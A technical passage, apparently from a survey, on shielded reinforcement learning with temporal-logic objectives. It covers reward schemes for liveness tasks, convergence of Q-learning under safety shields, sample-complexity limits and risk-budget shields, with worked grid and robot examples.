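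Their method applies to absolute liveness properties, which a satisfying run still satisfies after any finite sequence is added in front of it. Examples are G F b, F G c and F goal. The liveness property G(request → F serve) is not an absolute liveness property, because a run without requests satisfies it, but adding an unanswered request at the beginning makes it false.

The MDP must also be communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. In such an MDP, the highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness task is either 0 or 1. The agent can always recover from a mistake, so maximising the average reward can't lead it to risk permanent failure for more frequent rewards.

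The product can have traps even when the MDP has none. For the task F G c ∨ F G ¬c, an agent that has guessed "c forever" can't switch to "¬c forever". Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state. A reset, like a guess, does not change the environment's state, so the shield should not block it. Accepting transitions earn a reward of 1, resets earn a negative reward, and all other transitions earn 0.

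The penalty has to be large enough that resetting forever is worse than stopping. Let m be the lowest long-run frequency of resets among policies that reset forever and always take the same action in the same product state. If c is below −1/m, all these policies have a negative average reward, whereas a policy that stops resetting has an average of at least 0. An optimal policy therefore resets only finitely often. If its average reward is positive, it takes accepting transitions infinitely often after the last reset. The steps before that reset don't matter, because an absolute liveness property still holds when any finite beginning is added to a run that satisfies it.

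The learning algorithm, differential Q-learning, keeps an estimate ρ of the best average reward. After each step, it computes the error

e = reward − ρ + max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)

It then adds α · e to Q(x, a) and a fixed multiple of α · e to ρ. The convergence theorem requires suitable step sizes and infinitely many updates of every state-action pair, with no pair updated disproportionately more often than another. In the group's experiments without restarts, the method reliably found optimal policies, while earlier schemes failed on products with traps.

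The patrol MDP is not communicating, even under a safety shield, because the robot can't leave the dock. A shield built from the full winning region makes it communicating by leaving only the start and the goal. For properties that also remain true when any finite beginning is removed, such as G F b, Kazemi and colleagues relax the condition slightly to allow states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.

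### Choosing a scheme

For a finite shielded MDP with restarts, the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues is a sensible default. It has a convergence proof and only one number to choose, and it is also the basis of their algorithm for ranking safety above the rest of the task. The alternatives suit more specific cases:

| Situation | Scheme | What the engineer sets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task finishes | Reward machine | Reward on completion, discount close to 1 | Does not cover endless tasks |
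| Endless task, restarts available | Bozkurt and colleagues | r | Slow when r has to be very small |
| Endless task, experience is expensive | Shao and Kwiatkowska | U, γ and K | Safe values depend on averages that may be unknown |
| Endless task, a policy with success probability 1 exists | Hahn and colleagues | ζ | Ties, and errors if table entries start too high |
| Several recurring goals, partial success is useful | Hasanbeig and colleagues | Reward and discount | The guarantee depends on an unspecified discount |
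| Absolute liveness, no restarts, communicating MDP | Kazemi and colleagues | Reset penalty | Most traps in the environment rule it out |

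## Whether learning still converges under the shield

As Alshiekh and colleagues proposed, the convergence theorem for Q-learning has to apply to the shielded MDP, where the blocked actions don't exist. The same approach works for automaton-based rewards if the shield meets certain conditions.

### From the shield to one finite MDP

Let s be the state of the environment, g the state of the shield and q the state of the LDBA for the liveness part. The learner's state is the triple x = (s, g, q). Its actions are those that the shield allows, plus any guessing moves available in q. After an ordinary action a,

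P(x′ | x, a) = P(s′ | s, a)

if g′ and q′ are the states that the shield and the automaton enter on this step, and 0 otherwise. The next triple therefore depends only on the current triple and the action, as an MDP requires. If s, g and q each have finitely many values, this MDP is finite.

Alshiekh and colleagues make this argument for the environment and the shield, without an automaton, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeats it for shields whose corrections and restrictions never change.

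Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. prove their reward theorems for every finite MDP, so the theorems also hold for the shielded MDP. The automaton remains suitable too, because an automaton that is good for MDPs works with every finite MDP, including one with fewer actions.

The last step is Q-learning, which finds the highest return if the step sizes are suitable and the learner tries every allowed action infinitely often in every state it can reach. The patrol robot can't do this in a single run, since it has to try docking and can never leave the dock. With restarts and ε-greedy exploration, it can. Suppose the product has N states, at most m actions are available in each, and every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. The learner can get to any reachable state in at most N − 1 steps. In an episode of N steps, it therefore tries any given action in any given reachable state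 with a probability of at least

(ε · p_min / m)ᴺ

This number may be tiny, but it is positive and the same in every episode, so with probability 1 the learner tries the action infinitely often. The calculation assumes a constant ε. If ε falls too quickly, the learner can stop trying the action after finitely many episodes.

The trainer has to reset the shield and the automaton together with the environment, or the shield could start an episode in a state left over from the previous one. When an episode ends at its time limit, the last update should still include the value of the next state. Otherwise, the learner would treat the time limit as part of the environment and favor visits that come before it.

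The learner therefore converges to a policy with the highest satisfaction probability in the shielded MDP. The steps come from separate papers:

| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| The environment and a fixed shield form an MDP | Alshiekh and colleagues |
| The highest return gives the highest satisfaction probability | Hahn and colleagues, Bozkurt and colleagues |
| Q-learning finds the highest return | Regehr and Ayoub |
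| The shield excludes no better safe policy | Oh and colleagues, for ordinary rewards |

None of these papers contains the combined result for a shield with automaton-based rewards. It follows from their theorems taken together, but the last step needs a separate proof for satisfaction probabilities.

### What the learner converges to

The shield removes policies from the original MDP, and if it removes a safe policy by mistake, the best remaining policy could be worse than the one removed. An exact shield doesn't make this mistake, so the highest probability of satisfying the liveness part in the shielded MDP equals the highest probability of completing the whole task among all policies that are safe with probability 1.

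Any policy for the shielded MDP is also a policy for the original MDP, because a policy can use memory to track the shield's state. All runs of such a policy are safe, so a run completes the whole task exactly when it satisfies the liveness part.

Conversely, a policy that is safe with probability 1 would stay safe even if an opponent picked the outcomes, so every state it can reach is in the safety winning region. An exact shield blocks only actions that can lead outside that region, so the policy never takes a blocked action.

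A policy that is safe with probability 1 can therefore take blocked actions only after histories with probability 0. Replacing those actions with allowed ones changes no probabilities and gives a policy for the shielded MDP. Policies that are safe with probability 1 and policies for the shielded MDP thus achieve the same success probabilities.

If the abstraction is correct but too coarse, only the first half of the proof holds. The learner still converges to the best policy the shield allows, but the shield may exclude a better safe policy. Even an exact shield can exclude a better policy that accepts some risk, such as taking the ledge once when the detour is closed.

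Oh and colleagues prove a similar equality for discounted rewards under a post-shield. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the shield executes when the learner chooses a. The shield leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) therefore takes exactly the safe actions as its values, and for any function F,

max F(s, φ(s, a)) over all a = max F(s, b) over safe b

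If F(s, b) is the reward for action b plus the discounted value of the next state, this shows that the learner's problem has the same optimal values as the problem restricted to safe actions. F can also include the state-dependent discounts of Bozkurt and colleagues, so the equality also holds for their rewards.

The paper also covers nearly optimal policies, which matters because training always stops after finitely many steps. If the return of the learner's policy is within 0.01 of the best return under the shield, the executed policy is safe and its return is within 0.01 of the best safe policy's. According to Oh and colleagues, convergence results for some other algorithms also carry over, including an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and its values together. The conditions on step sizes and exploration must hold in the shielded MDP.

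Bozkurt and colleagues reach a related result without a shield. They show that a policy maximizes the probability of staying safe if and only if it always chooses among the safest actions, so an algorithm can remove all the others. If the maximum probability is 1, the remaining actions are those an exact shield would allow.

### When the shield's memory is hidden

The argument requires the learner to observe the shield's state. To see what happens otherwise, suppose the patrol robot can reach the goal from the start by lift or by stairs. The lift always gets it there. The stairs get it there half the time and otherwise leave it at the start. The lift overheats easily, so the robot must try the stairs at least once between two lift rides:

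G(lift → X(¬lift W stairs))

The shield keeps track of whether the lift must rest. If the robot chooses the lift too soon, a post-shield makes the robot wait at the start instead. The best policy takes the lift whenever it is available and the stairs otherwise.

A learner that can't observe the shield's memory has only one table entry for choosing the lift at the start. Suppose it records results under the action it chose and explores with ε = 0.1, so it picks its preferred action 95% of the time. While it prefers the stairs, the lift is ready on 95% of its attempts to take it, so the lift seems better. Once it prefers the lift, the lift is ready on only 5% of those attempts, and the stairs seem better. As long as its estimates follow recent experience, the preference can keep reversing. If exploration stops while it prefers the lift, the robot rides once and then waits forever, failing the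 task without ever breaking the safety rule.

Adding one bit to the learner's state solves the problem. A pre-shield's mask would also work here, because it shows whether the lift is available. The mask is not enough for the water tank, because it is the same one second and two seconds after a valve change. It allows only the current setting both times, although the agent has to wait longer in the first case.

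A learner can sometimes find an optimum without seeing the memory. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, studies restrictions that depend on the sequence of actions the agent took to reach a state. For a known, deterministic environment, he proves that the learner can still find the optimum of the unrestricted problem if and only if, for every non-goal state s and action a, some permitted sequence of actions leads to s and leaves a permitted there.

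Chen gives two examples in a four-by-four grid where the robot starts in the top left corner. In the first, the robot may not move right twice in a row. If it has just moved right into the second cell of the top row, it can't move right again. But it can also reach that cell by going down, right and up, and then it may move right. The condition holds for this and every other cell. In the second example, the robot may move right only immediately after moving down. No downward move leads into the top row, so the robot can never move right there, and the condition fails.

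When the condition holds, the restriction changes how often the learner tries an action in a state, but not where the action leads. Each table entry therefore still has a fixed target, provided the maximum in the update ranges over all actions. This reasoning doesn't require a deterministic environment, so it should extend to random transitions.

However, Chen's condition is of limited use for safety shields. A shield for "never crash" blocks rushing on the floor every time, so the condition fails. Even when it holds, the learner may find a policy that the shield blocks. If the goal in Chen's first example were in the top right corner, the best unrestricted policy would be to move right three times. The shortest permitted route takes five steps, because the robot must make another move between consecutive moves right. If the shield stays in place after training, the engineer needs the best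 policy under the shield, so the learner should observe the shield's memory.

### When replacements vary

For a post-shield, Alshiekh and colleagues also require that when the learner's ranking contains no safe action, the shield choose the replacement from a fixed probability distribution. This distribution may depend on the ranking and on the states of the environment and the shield, but not on time.

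Suppose a shield replaces "rush" with "wait" the first 1,000 times and with "creep" the next 1,000 times. A learner that records the results under "rush" and averages them would estimate the probability that rushing reaches the charger at about 0.25. The correct value was 0 when the shield substituted "wait" and is 0.5 when it substitutes "creep". If the shield then keeps substituting "creep", the estimate approaches 0.5, because Q-learning converges from any starting table. If the shield keeps switching, with each phase ten times as long as the one before, the average swings between about 0.05 and 0.45 forever.

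This problem can occur with the option in Pranger and Könighofer's library that replaces a blocked action with the allowed action that has the highest Q-value, because the replacement can change as the learner updates its Q-table.

A Q-learner can avoid the problem by recording each result under the executed action. Creeping has the same possible outcomes whether the learner or the shield chose it, so the entry for "creep" has a fixed target even if the replacements vary. The replacements then affect only which actions the learner tries, and it must still try every allowed action infinitely often to converge. This doesn't work for SARSA, because SARSA learns the values of the policy the agent follows, including the shield's replacements.

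Even with fixed replacements, a finite training run can end with a poor policy. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot in a 15-by-9 grid to visit two coloured regions in a given order while another agent circled the centre. The shield prevented collisions with the walls and the other agent. The robot submitted either one action or three ranked actions, and in some runs it was penalized for rejected actions. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty found the optimal path.

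The ranking gives the learner more information per step. After a rejected action, the learner updates at least two table entries if it submits one action, and up to four if it submits three. The effect of penalties is less clear. In the nine-by-nine grid, a shielded robot with a ranking of three and penalties reached the maximum reward. In theory, a penalty recorded only for the rejected action does not change the best allowed action. The suboptimal paths in the larger grid therefore probably came from too little exploration, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

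### When the shield changes during learning

Some methods build the shield during training because no model exists beforehand. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) uses a safety margin that adapts as the agent learns about its environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) computes shields from an approximate automaton of the environment, learned from the agent's experience. The argument for fixed shields does not prove convergence when the shield changes during training, but convergence is still possible, since the 2020 paper includes a convergence guarantee for its own algorithm.

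Q-learning provably converges if the shield eventually stops changing. After the last change, it is ordinary Q-learning that starts from the Q-values learned so far, so it converges to an optimum of the final shielded MDP. For example, a shield might record every transition it observes and allow each action until that action has led to danger. A finite MDP has finitely many transitions, so this shield changes only finitely often. However, it allows the robot to rush until rushing has wrecked it once. In the experiments of Waga and colleagues, the dynamic shield greatly reduced the number of undesired events during training but did not eliminate them.

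The final shield can also permanently block an action that is safe enough to allow. Suppose an action fails once in a hundred attempts on average, and the shield blocks any action with an estimated failure rate above 5%. If the first attempt fails, the estimate is 100% and the shield blocks the action. The learner then never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Learning still converges, but to the optimum of a needlessly restricted MDP. If a few failures are tolerable, the shield should start from a cautious prior estimate or require a minimum number of attempts before it blocks an action permanently.

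If the shield never stops changing, the learner's target may keep changing too. The survey describes shields that tighten or relax their risk threshold during training. Suppose such a shield keeps switching between blocking and allowing the ledge while the detour is closed. For a task that requires one visit to the goal, the highest achievable probability of success then alternates between 0 and 0.9. An engineer can avoid this by freezing the shield after a set number of episodes and continuing to train.

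Some changes to the shield do not threaten convergence, because the learner's state can be extended to include them. For example, a shield may enforce a lower speed limit whenever a warning light is on. If the learner's state includes the light, the shield is a fixed function of that state. The same applies to a shield that switches among finitely many versions by a fixed rule, as long as the learner can observe the current version and everything the rule depends on. A shield that rebuilds its automaton from new data is harder to handle, because the new automaton may have different states, and a table indexed by the old states would no longer match them.

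### When removed actions disconnect the environment

Learning without restarts needs a communicating MDP, meaning one where the agent can get from any state to any other, but a shield can remove the only way back from some states. Suppose a robot has to visit a goal in the north room repeatedly, and a ramp leads down to the south room. The only way back is a ledge, where the robot crashes one time in ten. After a crash, a repair crew returns it to the north room. This MDP is communicating without a shield. An exact shield for "never crash" blocks the ledge, so the robot can no longer leave the south room.

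This makes exploration harmful. The convergence theorem for average-reward learning requires the learner to try every action infinitely often, including taking the ramp. In a continuous run, after the robot takes the ramp once, it can never visit the goal again.

The reset action of Kazemi and colleagues does not fix this. To prove that it keeps the product MDP connected, they describe a path between any two product states in which the agent returns the environment to its initial state, resets the automaton, and then travels to the target. The shield blocks the first part of this path. They also suggest automatically resetting the automaton, with a penalty, whenever it enters a state from which it can no longer accept. This speeds up learning but does not move the robot out of the south room.

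An engineer can check for this problem before training by testing whether the shielded MDP is communicating, meaning that a single end component contains all its states and actions. The algorithm for finding end components needs only the transition graph. If the shielded MDP fails the test, a shield built from the full winning region may help. In this example, that shield would also block the ramp, so the robot would stay in the north room.

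If both rooms contained a goal, however, the full winning region would include both, and the robot still couldn't return north. It could complete its task in either room, but the theorem would not apply. The simplest solution is a reward scheme with restarts.

### Why r must shrink

In the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, how small r must be depends on the shielded MDP. Suppose the shield blocks the ledge and the remaining detour reaches the goal with a probability of only 0.001 per step. A robot that keeps taking the detour still visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1. Suppose there is also a one-way door that leads with probability 0.5 to a room where the robot is at a goal on every step forever, and otherwise to a safe dead end.

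The value of the detour follows from the formula for the patrol robot, 1/(1 + r/p), with p = 0.001:

| r | Value of the detour | Value of the door | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | door |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | practically tied |
| 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.50 | detour |

At r = 0.01, Q-learning converges to the optimal values, but these values favour a policy that fails half the time.

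The value is low because the robot has to wait before every visit. Each visit takes about 1/p steps, and each step outside the goal reduces the remaining value by a fraction r². The robot therefore loses about r²/p per visit, which is r/p times the reward of r that the visit earns. If the robot could stay at the goal after its first success, it would have to wait only once, and the value would be about 1/(1 + r²/p). This gives 0.91 at r = 0.01 and 0.999 at r = 0.001.

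More generally, if the door succeeds with probability u, the detour has the higher value when

r < p · (1 − u)/u

For p = 0.001, r must be below 0.001 if u = 0.5, below about 0.0001 if u = 0.9, and below about 0.00001 if u = 0.99. An engineer who knows p and u can calculate this limit, but a learner without a model has to estimate both.

Blocking a fast route can lower p, so a value of r that worked without the shield may be too large with it.

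This can't happen if some policy completes the whole task with probability 1 and the original r led to such a policy. That policy never risks a violation, so an exact shield allows it. The shield only removes other policies, so this one still has the highest return. A larger r can also be sufficient with the shield than without it. For example, if the detour succeeds with a probability of 0.0005 per step and r = 0.01, its value is about 0.05, compared with 0.08 for always taking the ledge, so an unshielded learner would choose the ledge. If the shield blocks the ledge and the only other option is to dock, the learner chooses the detour.

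No fixed r works for every MDP, because p can always be smaller. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that some kinds of translation from LTL to rewards can't exist when the transition probabilities are unknown.

An engineer might repeat the training with smaller and smaller values of r until the policy stops changing, which is a useful check but not proof. If the detour succeeds with a probability of 0.00001 per step, its value is about 0.001 at r = 0.01, 0.01 at r = 0.001 and 0.09 at r = 0.0001, so the learner would choose the door all three times.

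A very small r also makes errors shrink slowly. If the table entry for staying docked starts too high, each update with a step size of 1 multiplies the error by at most 1 − r². Halving the error takes about 6,900 updates at r = 0.01 and about 69 million at r = 0.0001, and smaller step sizes take longer.

Hahn and colleagues' scheme rates the detour correctly at every ζ because it doesn't discount the waiting steps, but its rewards can come very late. With the 2018 version at ζ = 0.99, the first reward on this detour comes after about 100,000 steps on average.

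### Why convergence gives no training time

Convergence describes what happens after infinitely many steps, but an engineer would rather know how many steps are enough. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee gives the number of samples the learner needs so that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, its policy is within a chosen distance of the best one. Ideally, this number depends only on these two choices and the size of the problem.

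Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a PAC guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth can be decided within a fixed number of steps. This includes "charge within five steps" but excludes "charge eventually", "charge infinitely often" and "never crash". Alur and colleagues also prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications in general.

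Rare transitions are the reason. Suppose a robot at the start can try door A or door B. Each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. In one MDP, door A leads to a room with the goal, where the robot can stay, and door B leads to a safe dead end. In a second MDP, the doors are swapped. After 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that neither door has opened, so the robot's experience is the same in both MDPs. Whichever door it chooses is wrong in one of them. More attempts would help here, but for any fixed number of attempts, a small enough probability creates the same problem.

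The transition graph used to build an exact shield removes part of this difficulty. The shield needs only this graph to guarantee safety with certainty, without any samples. This doesn't contradict the result of Alur and colleagues, because their learner doesn't have the graph. For liveness, the graph shows which door can lead to the goal, so it also solves the two-door example.

If the task can succeed with probability 1, the graph alone gives a successful policy. The robot can choose at random among the actions that keep it in the full winning region. Learning may still be worthwhile if the robot should also complete the task quickly or use little energy.

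The graph is not enough to identify the best policy if the highest achievable probability of success is between 0 and 1. Suppose either door can lead to either room. Door A, when it opens, leads to the goal with probability 0.9, and door B with probability 0.1. A second MDP has the same graph, but these probabilities are swapped. In both MDPs, choosing the wrong door lowers the success probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and the robot again has to wait for rare events to find out which door is better.

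A bound on the number of samples must therefore include a measure of how slow the environment is. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) use the recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy approaches satisfying the task in the limit. They prove that the number of samples their algorithm needs is polynomial in this time and the other relevant parameters. For the slow detour, the recurrence time grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. To calculate the sample bound before training, an engineer therefore needs an upper limit on the recurrence time.

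A fixed shield and the environment together form an MDP, so the bound of Perez and colleagues should also apply under a shield, using the recurrence time of the shielded MDP. But their algorithm is model-based. It estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them, so the bound does not apply to Q-learning with automaton-based rewards.

A known lower limit on the transition probabilities would also help, though learning can still take many attempts. The learner needs about 3,000 attempts to have 95% confidence of observing a transition with a probability of 0.001 at least once, and nearly 400,000 to estimate that probability to within 10% of its true value.

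The graph can reduce this work by showing which probabilities matter. Inside an accepting end component, the robot can succeed with probability 1 whatever the transition probabilities are. An engineer who knows these components can give the learner a reward of 1 for entering one, then let the robot choose at random among the component's actions. The slow detour is part of such a component, so its value would be 1 and the engineer wouldn't have to choose r. The learner would only have to estimate the chances of reaching each component, with little or no discounting along the way.

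This shortcut requires an exact graph of the whole product, and the shield's own model is often too small or too cautious for that.

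## Choosing between certain safety and a higher chance of success

An exact shield rules out every violation, and the learner then finds the best policy among those that remain. An engineer who accepted a small risk might get a much higher chance of completing the task. If S is the safety part of the specification and L the liveness part, there are three reasonable aims:

- Safety first: among the policies with the highest probability of satisfying S, find one with the highest probability of satisfying L.
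- Both together: find a policy with the highest probability of satisfying S and L in the same run.
- A risk limit: among the policies that violate S with probability at most p, find one with the highest probability of satisfying both.

Under the third aim, only runs that satisfy both parts count. Judging a learner on L alone would not distinguish a safe success from a success after a violation.

If some policy satisfies both parts with probability 1, all three aims lead to such a policy. They lead to different policies when ensuring safety lowers the chance of success.

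### A grid where the aims disagree

The five-by-six grid world of Bozkurt and colleagues contains such a conflict. The agent starts in a corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that runs into the edge or an obstacle stays where it is. The safety part, G ¬(d ∧ X d), forbids two consecutive steps in cell d. The liveness part, G F b ∧ F G c, requires the agent to settle in the right part of the grid and keep visiting cell b there.

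Two routes lead to the right part. The upper route passes through d, which has the edge of the grid above it and an obstacle below. When the agent tries to leave d, it slips up or down with a total probability of 0.2, which keeps it in d and breaks the safety rule. It can then try again, so it always completes the liveness part. The lower route avoids d but crosses two cells that lie between traps. The agent slips into a trap with probability 0.2 at each cell, so it gets through both with probability 0.8² = 0.64.

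A shield forces the agent onto the lower route. No action is certain to leave d, so d is outside the safety winning region, and the shield blocks every action that could lead there. In the cell to the left of d, the shield allows only "left", because a move up or down could slip sideways into d.

An agent can meet a risk limit between 0 and 0.2 by choosing its route at random. If the limit is 0.05, it can take the upper route with probability 0.25, since 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05.

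| Aim | Runs through d | Probability of S | Probability of L | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | none | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Risk limit of 5% | 25% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Risk limit of 10% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Both together | all | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

Maximizing the probability of both staying safe and finishing the task treats a violation and an unfinished task as equally bad. The agent breaks the rule in 20% of runs on the upper route and gets stuck in 36% of runs on the lower one. If a violation is more than 1.8 times as bad as getting stuck, the lower route does less harm on average. Putting safety first, by contrast, would send the agent past the traps on the lower route even if it broke the rule only once in a million runs on the upper one.

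### Learning the order of priorities without a shield

A shield needs a model of the environment. Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm puts safety first without one. It keeps three tables of estimates for the product of the environment, a safety automaton and an LDBA:

1. The first table estimates the probability of staying safe. Each safe step earns a small reward r, with a discount of 1 − r, so a run that stays safe forever has a return close to 1.
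2. The second table estimates the probability of satisfying the liveness part, using the two-discount rewards described earlier.
3. The third table estimates an ordinary performance reward, such as one for saving energy.

To choose an action, the algorithm first keeps those whose safety estimate is within a tolerance τ of the best. From these, it keeps the actions whose liveness estimate is within a second tolerance of the best. It usually takes the remaining action with the highest performance estimate, but with a small probability v it picks one of them at random. These random choices keep the agent returning to b when the performance reward would lead it elsewhere.

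The theorem guarantees that the algorithm converges to a policy that puts safety first, liveness second and performance third, if the two small rewards, the two tolerances and v are all small enough and the step size and exploration rate ε fall to zero at a suitable pace. The policy is only nearly optimal for performance, because an exact optimum may not exist. For example, if the agent must keep visiting b forever but earns a point for each step spent elsewhere, it can always earn a little more by visiting b less often.

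In the grid experiment, the safety reward was 0.0001 and the liveness reward was 0.01. The step size, both tolerances and v fell from 0.5 to 0.05, and ε fell from 0.5 to 0.005. Training took 131,072 episodes of 1,024 steps each, or about 134 million steps. The agent learned to take the lower route. Next to d, it had eliminated the same actions an exact shield would block.

These settings don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. In the cell to the left of d, an agent that tries to move down slips into d with probability 0.1 and then breaks the rule with probability 0.2. The risk of the action is therefore 0.02, so a tolerance of 0.05 would keep it if the estimates were exact. The learned policy eliminated it anyway, possibly because the estimates still fluctuated. An engineer who uses this algorithm should set the final safety tolerance below the smallest risk that matters.

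The algorithm doesn't protect the agent during training. With probability ε, it picks from all the available actions, including unsafe ones, and it can only learn that an action is unsafe from violations. It therefore suits training in simulation. An engineer could then use the learned set of safe actions as a mask on the real robot, although the mask would be only as reliable as the simulator and the estimates.

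The other unshielded option, maximizing both together, is simpler. The engineer gives the learner an automaton for the whole formula and uses the same two-discount rewards. The existing theorems apply directly, but the learner again has to discover violations by trial and error.

### Why limits on single actions do not limit the total risk

A shield can also enforce a risk limit, but checking each action separately is not enough. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains why with a small MDP. The agent may reach a bad state with a probability of at most 0.1 within four steps, and a policy meets this limit if it takes the risky action B at most once. The survey considers three rules for a shield:

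- Allow B whenever the agent could still meet the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards.
- Allow B only if the agent hasn't taken it before.
- Never allow B.

The survey adopts the first rule because it resembles the rule for exact shields. But the shield applies the rule afresh at every step, so the agent can take B every time. If taking B once carries a risk of 0.1, taking it four times carries a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The second rule keeps the total within the limit, but the survey considers such rules conservative because they count risks that the agent has already survived. But a limit on a whole mission has to count those risks because it also covers the runs in which the agent did not survive. The third rule works in this example, but in other MDPs it can block every action even though a safe policy exists.

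The shields for the survey's delivery drone followed the first rule. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training, and the shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% also led to a higher reward than no shield. But these thresholds limit only the risk that remains after a single action if the drone then flies as safely as possible for the rest of the 20 steps. They do not limit the risk of the whole flight. Even if the drone kept its risk to 5% in every stretch of 20 steps, its chance of crashing over 50 stretches could be about 92%.

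The δ-shields of Jansen and colleagues, which compare each action's risk with that of the safest action, have the same weakness. Jansen and colleagues note that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. They also consider judging each action by the worst decisions that could follow, but this may leave the agent with no allowed action.

These shields can still help a great deal. In Pac-Man mazes of increasing size, Jansen and colleagues trained agents for 300 episodes with and without a shield that looked ten steps ahead:

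| Maze and ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% |
| 17 by 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% |
| 17 by 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% |
| 27 by 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps of foresight were too few to keep the player from being surrounded for long enough to win.

A threshold shield with fixed settings only removes actions from a finite MDP, so the theorems about liveness rewards and convergence still apply. The learner converges to the best policy that the shield allows, but this policy may exceed the intended risk. The reward automaton should cover the whole formula because violations are possible. In the grid, an automaton for L alone would give the upper route a value near 1 even though one run in five breaks the safety rule.

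The horizons are short because, if every step carries some unavoidable risk, the probability of staying safe forever is 0 under every policy. Putting safety first then rules out no action, maximizing the probability of safety and success together can't distinguish between policies, and no policy meets a risk limit below 1. The engineer has to specify how long the mission lasts before any of the three aims can help.

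### What a shield can know about risk

Risk limits pose a problem even when the threshold is well chosen, because no shield can always be both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues prove this for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.5, the proof uses a robot that enters the left or right room with equal probability. In each room, one action is safe and the other is certain to cause a violation. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms has a risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 1. When the robot chooses the dangerous action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right room. Blocking the action in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit, while allowing it in both fails to enforce the limit.

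A shield therefore has to make an assumption about runs that did not happen. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible in those runs. It allows every policy that meets the limit but also some that exceed it. Their pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and always enforces the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more than an exact shield did.

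They also build less restrictive shields from a log of the agent's behaviour. The construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then considers the recorded choices one by one. It adds a choice if even the riskiest policy the enlarged shield would allow stays within the risk limit. A useless choice early in the log can use up risk that a later choice needs, so for a liveness task the log should come from an agent that already pursues the task reasonably well.

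An online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each episode. The shield must not change within an episode, because Heck and colleagues show that updating it after every step can let the agent exceed the limit, even if each shield is safe on its own.

In one experiment, a drone had to make deliveries with a risk limit of 20%. Without a shield, an agent trained only for reward had a risk of 24%. The shields had these effects:

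| Shield | Risk of a violation | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed threshold for each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The threshold shield had no effect here, while the shield built from a log used the full risk limit and still allowed about two thirds of the agent's choices. A memoryless shield, which decides from the current state alone, is usually stricter than a shield with memory. But in a model of a battery-powered device, the memoryless shield allowed 92.4% of choices and the shield with memory allowed 90.8%.

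The liveness theorems apply directly when the shield is fixed and memoryless and the list of choices is finite, because the learner then faces a finite MDP with the original states. A shield built from a log depends on the whole history, but the log contains finitely many histories, and elsewhere the shield allows only the safest actions. The engineer can therefore freeze this shield, add its position in the log to the learner's state, and let the learner pick from the recorded choices and the safest actions. The result is again a finite MDP, though possibly a very large one. The online shield keeps changing and may never settle, so the engineer should freeze it before relying on a convergence theorem.

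### Spending a risk budget

A shield can avoid the problem of the two rooms if the agent decides in advance how to divide its risk between them. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to the state, which works as a risk budget. It starts at the limit p. With each action, the agent also chooses a new budget q′ for every possible next state s′, under two conditions:

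expected value of q′ ≤ q, and q′ ≥ β(s′) for every s′

Here β(s′) is the lowest probability of violating the safety rule that the agent can achieve from s′, or a close upper bound on it. In a state that violates the rule, β is 1.

In the survey's example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If B fails with probability 0.1, the first condition becomes 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · q′ ≤ 0.1, so q′ must be 0 if the agent survives. The shield then blocks any further B.

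The budget also allows random choices. If each route through the grid is treated as a single choice and the limit is 0.1, the agent can take each route with probability 0.5, assigning a budget of 0.2 to the upper route and 0 to the lower one, since 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.1. In d, it then uses its budget of 0.2 for the attempt to leave. This gives the 10% row of the earlier table.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the state and the budget meets the limit under this shield. If β is exact, the best of these policies also earns the highest discounted reward of any policy that meets the limit. If β is only an upper bound, its reward approaches this optimum as the bound improves, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p. The proof takes any policy that meets the limit and sets each budget to that policy's actual risk, which gives a policy with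 the same behaviour under the shield.

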